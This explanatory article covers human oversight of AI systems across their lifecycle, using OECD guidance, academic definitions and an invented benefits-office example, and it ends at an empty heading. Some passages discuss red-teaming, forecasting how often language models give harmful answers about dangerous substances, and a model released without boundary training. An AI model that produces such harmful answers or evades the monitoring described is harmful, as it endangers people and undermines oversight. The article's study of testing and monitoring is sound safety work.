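# Human oversight across the lifecycle of an AI system

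## The stages of an AI system's life and the meaning of oversight

Lifecycle oversight is the idea that people should supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) system while engineers design and test it, while an organisation uses it, and until it is switched off. It matters most for systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, because people may discover a fault in such a system only after months of use. *Advancing accountability in AI*, published in 2023, is one of the main statements of the idea. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries that writes policy standards for governments, and calls on everyone who helps build or run an AI system to manage its risks throughout the system's life.

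The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in 2023, defines an *AI system* as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Systems differ in how much they do on their own and how much they keep changing after release. Some writing on oversight covers automated decisions of any kind, including those made by programs that only apply fixed rules.

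### From planning to retirement

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a day and buys a tool that reads each one and either clears it for payment or flags it as suspect. The tool gets 1% of claims wrong, so each day it flags sound claims or clears faulty ones 100 times. The software company that develops and supplies the tool is its *provider*. The office, which uses the tool in its own work, is the *deployer*.

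The OECD divides the life of such a system, its *lifecycle*, into seven phases.

- **Plan and design.** The company and the office settle what the tool is for and what a flag does to a claim. Whether a flag can stop a payment by itself is a question for this phase.
- **Collect and process data.** The company gathers past claims, along with records of which ones turned out to be faulty. If investigators used to look harder at some districts than at others, the records will show more faulty claims there, whatever the truth was.
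- **Build or adapt the model.** The company trains a model, the part of the software that picks up patterns from the records, or adjusts one that already exists.
- **Test.** Engineers run the tool on claims it has not processed before and compare its answers with the known ones. The 1% figure would first appear here.
- **Deploy.** The company makes the tool available for real use.
- **Operate and monitor.** Claims go through the tool every day, and people collect and examine information about how it performs.
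- **Retire.** The office switches the tool off and has to decide what happens to the stored records and to the claims still in the queue.

The phases often repeat, and the OECD adds that they need not come in this order. Suppose that in the tool's second year parliament changes the rules on savings. New claims now differ from those in the training records, and the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. Such a change in a system's inputs or performance over time is called *drift*. The company gathers newer claims, retrains the model, tests it and releases an update, so the tool goes through four earlier phases again while the office keeps paying people. If the new version is worse, the office can return to the old one, which is called *rollback*. It can also retire the tool, a decision that may come at any point while the system is in operation.

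An update also affects the staff. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for those institutions, includes a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, because new logic can make earlier training obsolete. For example, a caseworker who has learned that the tool makes errors on hyphenated surnames will keep looking for that fault after the company has fixed it and introduced a different one.

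### Oversight, control, monitoring, audit, accountability

*Human oversight* means that people deliberately watch an AI system, judge what they see and are able to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines it more fully as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it, so a caseworker who happens to notice an odd flag does not count. Intervening can mean correcting one output, passing a case upwards, halting the process or having the model retrained.

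*Monitoring* is the part of oversight that involves collecting and examining information about a system in use. Someone who counts the day's flags is monitoring, but oversight also requires the judgement to decide whether the count is alarming and the power to pause the tool.

*Control* is harder to define. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize writers on AI for conflating it with oversight, and distinguish the two by timing and level. Control acts before or while a system runs, at the level of daily operation, and aims to prevent failures. In the benefits office, a fixed rule that the tool may never stop payments to a household with a newborn would be control. Oversight either operates at the level of policy and governance or happens after the event. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones, as appeals, incident reports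 and liability for harm do. The two still depend on each other, because oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately needs some means of control.

Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight does not fit well with the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. If a caseworker must approve every flag and rejects a wrong one before the letter goes out, Gaube and colleagues would call that real-time oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood list compulsory human approval under control. If an incident report is filed and helps to prevent a similar mistake a year later, Manheim and Homewood accept it as "passive" oversight even though nobody stepped in, while Gaube and colleagues make intervention part of the definition. The line between control and oversight is also not entirely clear, since Manheim and Homewood recognise an "active" oversight in which a person watches in real time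 and steps in.

Manheim and Homewood concede that the label can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. In their example, a human inspector at the end of a factory line oversees the system from outside if "the system" means only the machinery, but is one of its controls if it also includes the inspector, even though the work is the same. The caseworker who approves flags is in this position. They leave the choice to management, provided that management documents the arrangement's purpose and how it achieves that purpose. For following a system through its whole life, it seems best to draw on both sides and count as oversight both review after the event and someone's ability to act on what the review finds.

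An *audit* is an examination of records and practices against a standard, carried out at intervals and often by outsiders. The EDPS checklist distinguishes it from the daily work of operators, who can override a decision or stop the whole system. Auditors review the logs afterwards, perhaps a 10% sample. They can also examine the overseers. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an earlier EDPS paper on the same subject, cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show whether the officers agreed with the recommendations or had stopped thinking about them.

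*Accountability* concerns who has to answer for what happened. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. According to the OECD, the extent of that obligation depends on a person's or organisation's role, the context and their ability to act. The director of the benefits office may therefore be accountable for flags she has never seen, while a clerk who looks at flags all day may be accountable for very few of them. Oversight makes it easier to hold people to account, if only because it leaves records, but an office can monitor a system closely without making anyone answerable for the results.

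### Before, during and after use

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. At design time, a panel at the benefits office might review the test results and refuse to release the tool. At run time, a caseworker might cancel a flag, and at inspection time, a reviewer might read last month's decisions. Faas and colleagues note that laws and policies increasingly require run-time oversight. The EDPS considers it potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

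Whether something counts as "after the fact" depends on whose work one is looking at. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the deployer's cycle sits inside the provider's. Suppose the office reviews a week of flags every Friday and then raises the score at which the tool treats a claim as suspect. For the office, the review is inspection and the new threshold is a small design change. For the software company, both happen while the tool is in operation, because the provider's run time lasts from first deployment to retirement.

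### In the loop and on the loop

Two common terms describe a person's role while a system is producing outputs. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. When the office's tool proposes a flag, the caseworker is in the loop if the payment stops only after they click "approve", and on the loop if it stops at midnight unless they cancel the flag.

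Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, which lets nothing out while it stays shut, and the person on the loop to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs without it. They contrast this with an older and influential scale of automation, on which "the computer acts if the human approves" is level five and "the computer acts unless the human objects in time" is level six. The scale treats the difference as one more small step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change of kind. The benefits office shows why. On a day when all the caseworkers are ill, no payments are stopped if a caseworker has to approve each stop, but every payment the tool has flagged is stopped if the tool acts unless a caseworker objects.

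Whether a review happens before the flags take effect matters more than how long it is delayed. If the office holds the day's flags until evening and releases them only after a review, the reviewer can still prevent each mistake, and Baum and Laux treat this as live supervision with a delay. If the flags take effect at once and the reviewer reads them in the evening, the review can change only what the tool does next. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) did this later kind of review when they read records of conversations between students and an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers.

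"In the loop" and "on the loop" both apply to run time because they describe a person's place in the process that turns a particular claim into a particular flag. When the company picks its training records, there is no flag yet to approve or cancel, and an auditor reading last year's logs is too late to do either. Baum and Laux extend "on the loop" slightly to cover periodic reviewers and people who set limits in advance and revise them later, but only while the provider still has the system in operation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) instead proposes extending the loop to requirements, design, development and governance. The aim is sensible, but if "in the loop" comes to mean "involved at some point", the term loses the useful distinction between approving a flag and being able to cancel one.

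A person can be in the loop without overseeing the system. A caseworker who has to click "approve" 400 times a day and no longer reads the claims is a necessary part of the process but supervises nothing. This tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough is usually called *automation bias*. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, so a caseworker who approves flags and also watches for faults in the tool has two jobs, which can interfere with each other.

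### Output, system behaviour and outcome

Overseers also look at different things. An *output* is a single result, such as one flag. *System behaviour* is the pattern across many outputs. An *outcome* is what happens to people or the world because somebody used the system.

Suppose the tool flags a claim from a cleaner whose hours change from week to week, because the income on her form does not match her March payslip. A caseworker sees that the two figures differ and lets the flag stand. The form asks for a yearly average, which she gave correctly, but the flag looks right to someone who checks only the tool's output.

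The fault is visible only across many decisions. If 2,000 of the day's 10,000 claims come from people with irregular hours, and 80 of the day's 100 mistakes are wrong flags on those claims, the error rate is 4% for this group and 0.25% for the other 8,000 claims. The overall rate is still 1%. This is why Gaube and colleagues assign the fairness of decisions between groups to a slower kind of oversight that uses data from days or weeks.

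The cleaner's family loses its income for five weeks and falls behind with the rent, which neither the flag nor the error rate shows. If the office had kept paying while it checked, the same wrong flag would have meant only a phone call for the family. Outcomes depend on what people do with outputs, so assessing outcomes requires looking beyond the software.

### A dashboard that nobody may act on

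Suppose the office now displays the error rates for each group on a screen. An analyst watches it every day and sees the rate for people with irregular hours rise. Neither she nor anyone she reports to has the authority to pause or change the tool. Is this oversight?

Watching a dashboard without the authority to intervene is not oversight by most of the definitions above. Gaube and colleagues count dashboards among the optional technology that supports oversight, and they treat authority as part of the ability to intervene. They also warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The EDPS also includes the ability to intervene in its definition. Sterz and colleagues allow for exceptions, since they describe oversight as supervision by a person "typically with the authority" to influence the system. They say a mere observer cannot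 be effective, but admit that their paper is less helpful for deciding what counts as oversight. Manheim and Homewood would probably be the most lenient, since they accept forms of oversight that only supply information for later.

The lenient reading works if the analyst's figures reach someone who can act on them, such as an outside regulator who can order changes. The screen, the analyst and the regulator then together amount to oversight, though it is slow. If the figures never leave the office, the office is only monitoring.

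Real institutions have come close to this. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Poland's job centres are a less clear case. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a profiling algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but in some places local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above.

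## What the OECD proposed in 2023 and how its guidance has developed

The OECD's February 2023 report treats monitoring as one part of managing risk. In 2024 the OECD updated its principles to say that people should be able to override a faulty system or take it out of service. In 2026 it gave companies a list of things to monitor. Its wording became more specific each time, though none of these texts is legally binding.

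### Four steps, repeated at every phase

The OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI* on 23 February 2023 to show how organisations can combine the existing ideas of the lifecycle and the risk management framework. A risk management framework is a set procedure for finding risks and dealing with them. The OECD based its version on several others, including the general standard ISO 31000 from the International Organization for Standardization and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In an early version from March 2022, contained in slides on classifying AI systems, the OECD (2022) proposed a risk assessment at each stage of the lifecycle. The assessment, known by the acronym DAMMA, began with defining the principles and people relevant to that stage.

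The 2023 procedure has four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. Suppose the benefits office and the software company go through them while planning the tool.

*Defining* means deciding the scope of the work, the criteria for judging risks, and which principles and people matter. The office might choose fairness as a principle, list claimants and caseworkers as the people concerned, and decide that a wrongly stopped payment is a serious harm.

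To *assess* is to look for what could go wrong and estimate how likely and how harmful it is. The OECD asks organisations to do this for individuals, in aggregate and for society, because small risks can add up to a larger one. One wrong flag delays one payment, but 100 a day add up to 25,000 over a year of 250 working days. If most of them affect people with irregular hours, the office has a problem that it couldn't detect by looking at any single case.

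To *treat* a risk is to end, prevent or reduce the harm, with effort proportionate to its likelihood and scope. The office could keep paying claimants while it checks their flags. To *govern* is to keep the other three steps going. Managers monitor and review the process "in an ongoing manner", keep records, consult people about the process and its results, and build a culture in which staff take risks seriously.

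The OECD wants organisations to follow these steps at each phase of the lifecycle and to use what they learn in one phase in the others. When the company collects past claims, for instance, it has to assess the risk that investigators looked harder at some districts. When the savings rules change and the error rate doubles, the office has to define the problem again, since the change may affect people nobody considered at the start, and choose a new treatment, perhaps manual checks until the company has retrained the tool. The OECD mentions indicators, standards, certification schemes and audits as ways to do this.

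### Monitoring the tool and monitoring the process

Monitoring appears twice in this scheme. In the "operate and monitor" phase of the lifecycle, people monitor the system, and under "govern" they monitor the risk management process. An organisation can do one without the other. The office might have an excellent dashboard but not have checked since the launch whether it is still looking for the right risks, or a committee might review its list of risks every quarter and never ask for the current error rate. A 2026 OECD glossary connects the two a little better by describing monitoring and reviewing as a continuous activity that checks both the risks and the steps taken to treat them.

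In its official summary of the 2023 report, the OECD says that risk management throughout the lifecycle can find and resolve situations that could adversely affect "a system's behaviour and outcomes". The summary does not use the phrase "human oversight", so it is an interpretation that human oversight continues after deployment. This interpretation is plausible because operation is one of the lifecycle phases, the risk management steps apply at every phase, and the OECD holds people and organisations accountable for carrying them out.

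The four steps do not specify how closely anyone has to watch the system. A caseworker who reviews every flag would fit them, but so would a committee that meets every three months to read an automatically generated report. The steps are therefore good support for the view that responsibility continues after release, but weak support for the view that a person must look at individual decisions.

### Common guideposts and a new definition

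The OECD also had an expert group on AI risk and accountability, with members from companies, standards bodies and research institutes. The group worried that a growing number of incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more complex and costly to put into practice and make the rules harder to enforce. It planned to map the existing frameworks onto the four steps, compare their terms, and turn the results into advice for companies. An analysis of certification schemes and an interactive tool for comparing frameworks were to follow.

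In July 2023, Caira (2023) reported in *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* that, in the mapping, the main frameworks generally matched the four steps and most of the differences between them concerned "govern". The OECD's fuller comparison, the working paper *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, came out in November 2023. It concluded that all the frameworks it covered follow a similar risk management process and that some of their elements are functionally equivalent.

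Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the OECD had derived its four steps partly from ISO 31000 and NIST's framework, and the plan was then to compare them with frameworks from ISO and NIST, among others. The agreement also does not show that the common process prevents harm. It does mean that a company that has followed one framework will not have to start from scratch when a customer asks for another.

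The differences over "govern" matter more here because the OECD put continuing review in that step. According to the OECD, monitoring and review is a separate step in ISO 31000, whereas NIST includes it in a broader step on internal governance. The OECD considers the two approaches generally equivalent. That seems right about their content, although a separate step may be harder for a busy organisation to overlook.

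On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, also revised the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition, which Caira quoted in July, described a system that influences its environment by producing outputs for a given set of objectives. The new definition adds that systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD said it wanted to reflect that some systems can continue to evolve once they are in use.

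It is easy to see why such systems need continued checking. If the benefits tool kept learning from caseworkers' corrections, the 1% error rate from the test might no longer apply six months later. But the tool in the example changes only when the company retrains it, and its error rate still doubled because the claims had changed. So drift is a reason to keep watching systems that don't learn during use, for which the new definition gives no such reason.

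The definition has had more influence than most of the OECD's other writing on AI. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted it, as the OECD (2024) noted in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*.

### The revised principles of 2024

The same report, from April 2024, prepared a wider revision of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the OECD's AI principles. The OECD still considered its description of the lifecycle accurate, but proposed replacing its two levels with a single list of phases because NIST and the OECD's own 2023 work on risk and accountability already used one. It also wanted to add knowing how to manage risks to the definition of "AI knowledge", the skills and resources needed to take part in the lifecycle.

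The revision that ministers adopted on 3 May 2024 added "retire/decommission" as the last phase of the lifecycle. In the summary of the 2023 report, the lifecycle had ended with operation and monitoring, which left no place for the decision to stop using a system.

In principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, the OECD now asks everyone who plays an active role in the lifecycle to put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The 2019 version said "capacity for human determination". The safeguards should also address risks from misuse and from uses outside the system's intended purpose. The benefits office would face the second risk if it bought a tool for housing claims and then used it on disability claims, where nobody had tested it.

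Under Principle 1.4, on safety, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. The OECD's background note on the revision describes this as happening "by human interaction", but those words are not in the principle itself. An automatic cut-off that stops the tool whenever the error rate passes 3% would therefore seem to satisfy the principle with no person involved.

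The OECD also expanded its text on risk management and moved it to principle 1.5, on accountability. Organisations should manage risks systematically in each phase of the lifecycle "on an ongoing basis", according to their roles and ability to act, and should co-operate with suppliers and users where appropriate. They should also keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later analyse the system's outputs and answer questions about them. If the cleaner from the earlier example asks why the tool flagged her claim, the office needs those records to answer her.

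The principles are clearer than the four steps about what organisations must be able to do to a system in use. The analyst at the benefits office could now tell her director that there ought to be a way to override the tool. But the principles don't specify who should have that power, or how high the error rate must rise before someone uses it.

### The due diligence guidance of 2026

The expert group's planned advice for companies became the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two OECD committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence here means the process by which a company identifies and prevents harm it might cause, and accounts for how it deals with that harm. The Guidance applies to AI an older OECD procedure for responsible business, under which companies should build responsible conduct into their policies, identify harms, stop or reduce them,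 track the results, report on their actions, and help to remedy the harm.

Much of this matches the four steps of 2023 under other names. The duty to remedy harm goes beyond them, and it matters most after deployment, when there are people to compensate. If the tool has wrongly stopped the cleaner's benefits for five weeks, the company can treat the risk by retraining it, but she will still be behind with the rent. The OECD expects a company that caused or contributed to a harm to provide a remedy or co-operate in one. A company linked to the harm only through a business partner should use its influence on that partner.

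The OECD addresses three groups of companies: those that supply data, money or hardware, those that develop and run AI systems, and those that use them. It warns that its own principles use "deploy" to mean making a system available for use, while a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act is an organisation that uses one. Most deployers under the Act therefore fall into the OECD's third group.

Most of the monitoring advice is for the second group, which would include the software company. The OECD suggests that such companies monitor a system's behaviour, its performance against agreed metrics, and its outcomes for signs of drift.

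Monitoring a system's behaviour includes collecting and evaluating what users report. The OECD groups it with appeals, overrides, incident response and decommissioning, none of which the analyst's dashboard had, so that people who find a fault have a way to act on it.

Metrics work only if somebody has agreed on them. Suppose the company and the office agree before release that the error rate may not exceed 1.5% overall or 3% for any large group of claimants. The tool exceeds the group limit on the first day, because 4% of its decisions on people with irregular hours are wrong, but it doesn't exceed the overall limit until the savings rules change and its error rate reaches 2%. The OECD suggests that companies document their monitoring strategy, including the metrics, thresholds, expected behaviour and what they will do if something goes wrong.

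The third item is oddly worded, because a company can detect drift without knowing what happened to any claimant. If "outcomes" means only the tool's results, the software company could follow this advice fully and never learn about the unpaid rent. The OECD goes further in its guidance on tracking. It recommends that companies consult affected communities and use data from the field to judge whether performance has improved or declined, and that they check whether risks they once accepted are still acceptable.

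In the part on assessing risks, the OECD advises companies to review how people are expected to use and oversee a system's outputs. It also recommends channels for users to report problems and appeal, support for outside researchers who study systems after release, and updates based on monitoring results. The guidance also covers response plans and suspending a system.

The OECD is less clear about how often a company should do all this. It calls "monitoring and reviewing" a continuous activity and gives "track" as the equivalent term in its due diligence work, but then says that companies track periodically, sometimes through outside audits. The difference is considerable for a tool that handles 10,000 claims a day. If the error rate doubles the day after a quarterly review, the office makes about 6,000 extra mistakes in the 60 working days before the next review.

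### What force the texts have

*Advancing accountability in AI* is a research report, and *Common guideposts* is a working paper. Both can inform laws and company policies, but neither binds governments or companies.

The Recommendation carries more weight. It is a political commitment, and the OECD expects the governments that sign up to do their best to follow it. It is not legally binding, unlike a Decision of the OECD Council, which binds every member that does not abstain. By December 2023, the 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had signed up to the Recommendation.

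Some evidence suggests that governments have acted on it. The OECD reported in 2024 that 41 of the 46 countries had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. It also counted 850 policy initiatives from these countries and the European Union. These figures measure what governments have announced or set up, not whether any benefits office checks its error rates. The OECD described arrangements for monitoring and evaluating the strategies as still rare.

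The 2026 Guidance is voluntary for companies, and the OECD warns them not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law, which always comes first. But National Contact Points, the government-run offices that handle complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, may use it when they consider cases about AI. The Guidance builds on those guidelines, which governments have committed to promote. Anyone can bring a complaint against a company to a National Contact Point, which offers mediation, must publish its conclusions in a final statement and may make recommendations.

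The OECD's most detailed advice on monitoring is in a voluntary text for companies, while the principles that governments have signed do not specify the details.

### The dispute over flexibility

The OECD chose not to list every risk that a company should look for. It argues that this "risk-agnostic" approach will keep the Guidance from going out of date as knowledge about AI changes. The OECD also points out that not every framework or risk is relevant to every company, so each should set its own priorities. For example, a bank that scores loan applications would need to look for very different risks than a factory that predicts when machines will break down.

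The OECD also argues that a company's due diligence should depend on its size and circumstances, how severe the harm is and how far the company is involved in it. A small firm may not have the staff for long consultations, and a very large one may run hundreds of AI systems. The OECD therefore suggests a short questionnaire for every new system, with a closer look only at those that show signs of high risk. It describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and expects companies to show that they set priorities credibly and not to shift their responsibility onto others, even though they need not resolve every problem at once.

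OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, responded critically to the Guidance in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It had pressed for a stronger text for two years and was disappointed that the final version did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment. It also criticised the OECD for saying too little about governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI, and wanted it to explain where other AI laws and standards fall short, especially on consulting affected people and on remedy. OECD Watch still considers the Guidance useful because it applies all six steps of due diligence to AI, covers suppliers and users as well as developers, and stresses the involvement of affected people.

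The complaint about missing risks is partly fair. The OECD does list high-risk uses, such as recruitment and access to public services, and it gives scattered examples of harm. In one example, which is close to the benefits office, a biased AI system in government welfare services leads to thousands of families having their aid cancelled. But the OECD uses that example to explain what makes a harm large in scope. A company cannot use such examples as a checklist of what to monitor.

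This matters for oversight because people tend to measure what they have already thought of. If nobody at the software company considers irregular hours, the tool can meet its overall target every day while 4% of decisions on claims involving irregular hours are wrong. A standard list of harms would probably not mention irregular hours either, but it could lead the company to compare error rates between groups of claimants. The OECD's worry that a list would become outdated is reasonable for harms from new kinds of AI, but it is a weaker argument for leaving out discrimination in welfare decisions, which is familiar enough for the OECD to use as an illustration. The OECD plans to publish models online that apply the Guidance to particular risks and users, and OECD Watch wants the most serious risks covered first.

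OECD Watch's complaint about other standards is harder to judge. The OECD states that existing frameworks treat consultation and remedy less fully than its own, but it does not show what each one lacks, which is presumably what OECD Watch had hoped for.

The Guidance is for companies, so it covers the firm that built the tool but not the public benefits office that uses it to stop payments, though the office can borrow the advice. Of these texts, only the Recommendation covers the office directly. Its principles apply to any organisation that deploys or operates AI, but they do not specify what the office should measure.

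## Oversight before release and the case for continuing it afterwards

The benefits office and the software company therefore have to decide for themselves what to measure. The best time to decide is before the tool handles a real claim, because choices made then limit what anyone can find out or change later.

### What people decide before release

The office and the company have to decide whether to build the tool at all. Manheim and Homewood argue that control works only if engineers can define in advance what a system may do or a person can judge its actions as they happen. Automatic fuel injection control in a car meets the first condition. It runs too fast for anyone to watch, but engineers know the situations it will face. Manheim and Homewood think engineers cannot design controls to contain a system's failures if the context changes or nothing limits what the system can do. They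 cite a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, who conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems. The benefits tool is an easier case because it can only clear or flag a claim.

Next, someone has to define what counts as an error. If the company's staff labeled a claim as faulty whenever an investigator opened a file on it, the tool will learn to predict investigations, and its test score will measure how well it predicts them.

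Something similar happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the US hospital software company Epic Systems released in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model calculates each patient's risk of it every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, explained that Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

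Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Singh's team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities, ignored alerts that came after a clinician had already stepped in, and got 0.63. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

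The choice of test matters as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's model in two ways. The model scored 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when every prediction counted. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The benefits office can likewise measure errors per claim or per person. With an error rate of 1% per claim, someone who has to file a claim every month has about an 11% chance of at least one mistake in a year, if the mistakes are independent.

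Engineers can also ask people to try to make the system fail, which is called *red-teaming*. Manheim and Homewood count this as oversight, although someone still has to fix the problems it finds or arrange to watch for them.

Designers also determine what later overseers can see and stop. Manheim and Homewood compare monitoring tools to a car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver can judge it. But if the company does not record whether claimants have irregular hours, no dashboard can show the error rate for that group. If the tool sends its flags straight to the payment system, nobody can hold them back for an evening review. The company can also roll back to the old version only if it has kept that version working.

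Finally, someone has to approve the release. The benefits tool should have two approvals, one from the company when it supplies the tool and one from the office when it starts to use it. The evidence will often be ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a choice between two versions of a model. It had trained only one of them on tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The other version did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and later concluded that leaving out the boundary tasks had been a mistake, made on imperfect information. It would be hard to blame the approver for misreading the scores. But if approvers write down such doubts,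 the people who monitor the system later will at least know where to look first.

### The argument in five premises

Why should people continue to oversee a system that has passed its tests and has been approved? The case for it rests on five premises:

1. Tests before release cannot rule out rare failures.
2. Systems, their users and their surroundings change.
3. Some harms appear only in use, or only when many decisions are added up.
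4. People who watch the system would notice such problems in time.
5. They could then do something about them.

If the first three premises are true, there will be problems left to find after release. Oversight is justified only if it can find those problems and lead to their correction. An office could employ ten people to watch a dashboard and still miss every fault, or find them all and be unable to change anything. The case for oversight also depends on the harm avoided being worth the cost of watching, which is easier to accept for a tool that can stop someone's income than for one that sorts holiday photos.

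### Rare failures and clean tests

Any reasonable test will reveal the tool's ordinary mistakes. But suppose the company is worried about one particular failure, in which the tool confuses a claimant with a dead person of the same name and closes the claim. If engineers run 10,000 test claims and this never happens, how often could it still happen in use?

Let p be the chance of this failure on any one claim. If the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p gets larger. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result is the one at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

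(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works well for more than about 30 tests.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is therefore 3 in 10,000. At 10,000 claims a day, this allows for three wrongly closed claims a day, or 750 in a year of 250 working days. The true rate may well be lower, or even zero. But a tool that made this mistake once a day on average would still have a 37% chance of passing every test. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a year, the company would need 7.5 million clean tests, as many claims as the office receives in three years.

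Drug safety experts use the same rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If only 100 of the 10,000 test claims came from widowed people, the upper bound for them would be 3%, however good the overall result was. The rule also assumes that testers would recognise a failure. When a drug is reported to have had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. In the benefits example, a wrongly closed claim might look correct unless someone checked whether the claimant was alive.

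In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. To show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash, a figure that follows from the rule of three and is reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release.

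Better evidence has since come from actual use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had data from over 270 million driverless miles, and its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. But Waymo had driven 92 million of those miles in Phoenix and fewer than 9 million in Atlanta, so it knows much less about rare crashes in Atlanta.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

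The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed and ignores how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question, so a question that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call a question's chance of producing an unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*.

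Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S be the share of questions that score above a given level. Among the highest scores, log S falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it to the level where S is 1 in 100,000. That level is their forecast of the score for the worst question among 100,000.

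In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to give specific harmful information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates give developers false confidence. They also found that the risk of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single question is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 10,000 questions has a 3 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 95%.

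This weakens the first premise a little, because a good test can reveal more about rare failures than a simple count suggests. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a benefits office, where a forecast of one wrongly closed claim a day could mean ten. The testers also have to know which failure they are looking for and be able to measure how close each case came to it. A tool that always gives the same answer to the same claim would need another measure, perhaps how near its score was to the threshold for flagging a claim.

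Jones and colleagues also assume that the questions a model receives after release resemble those in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that people may use it in new settings. They suggest also applying the method during deployment, to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. So even one of the better methods for testing before release would benefit from continued monitoring.

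### When the world no longer matches the test

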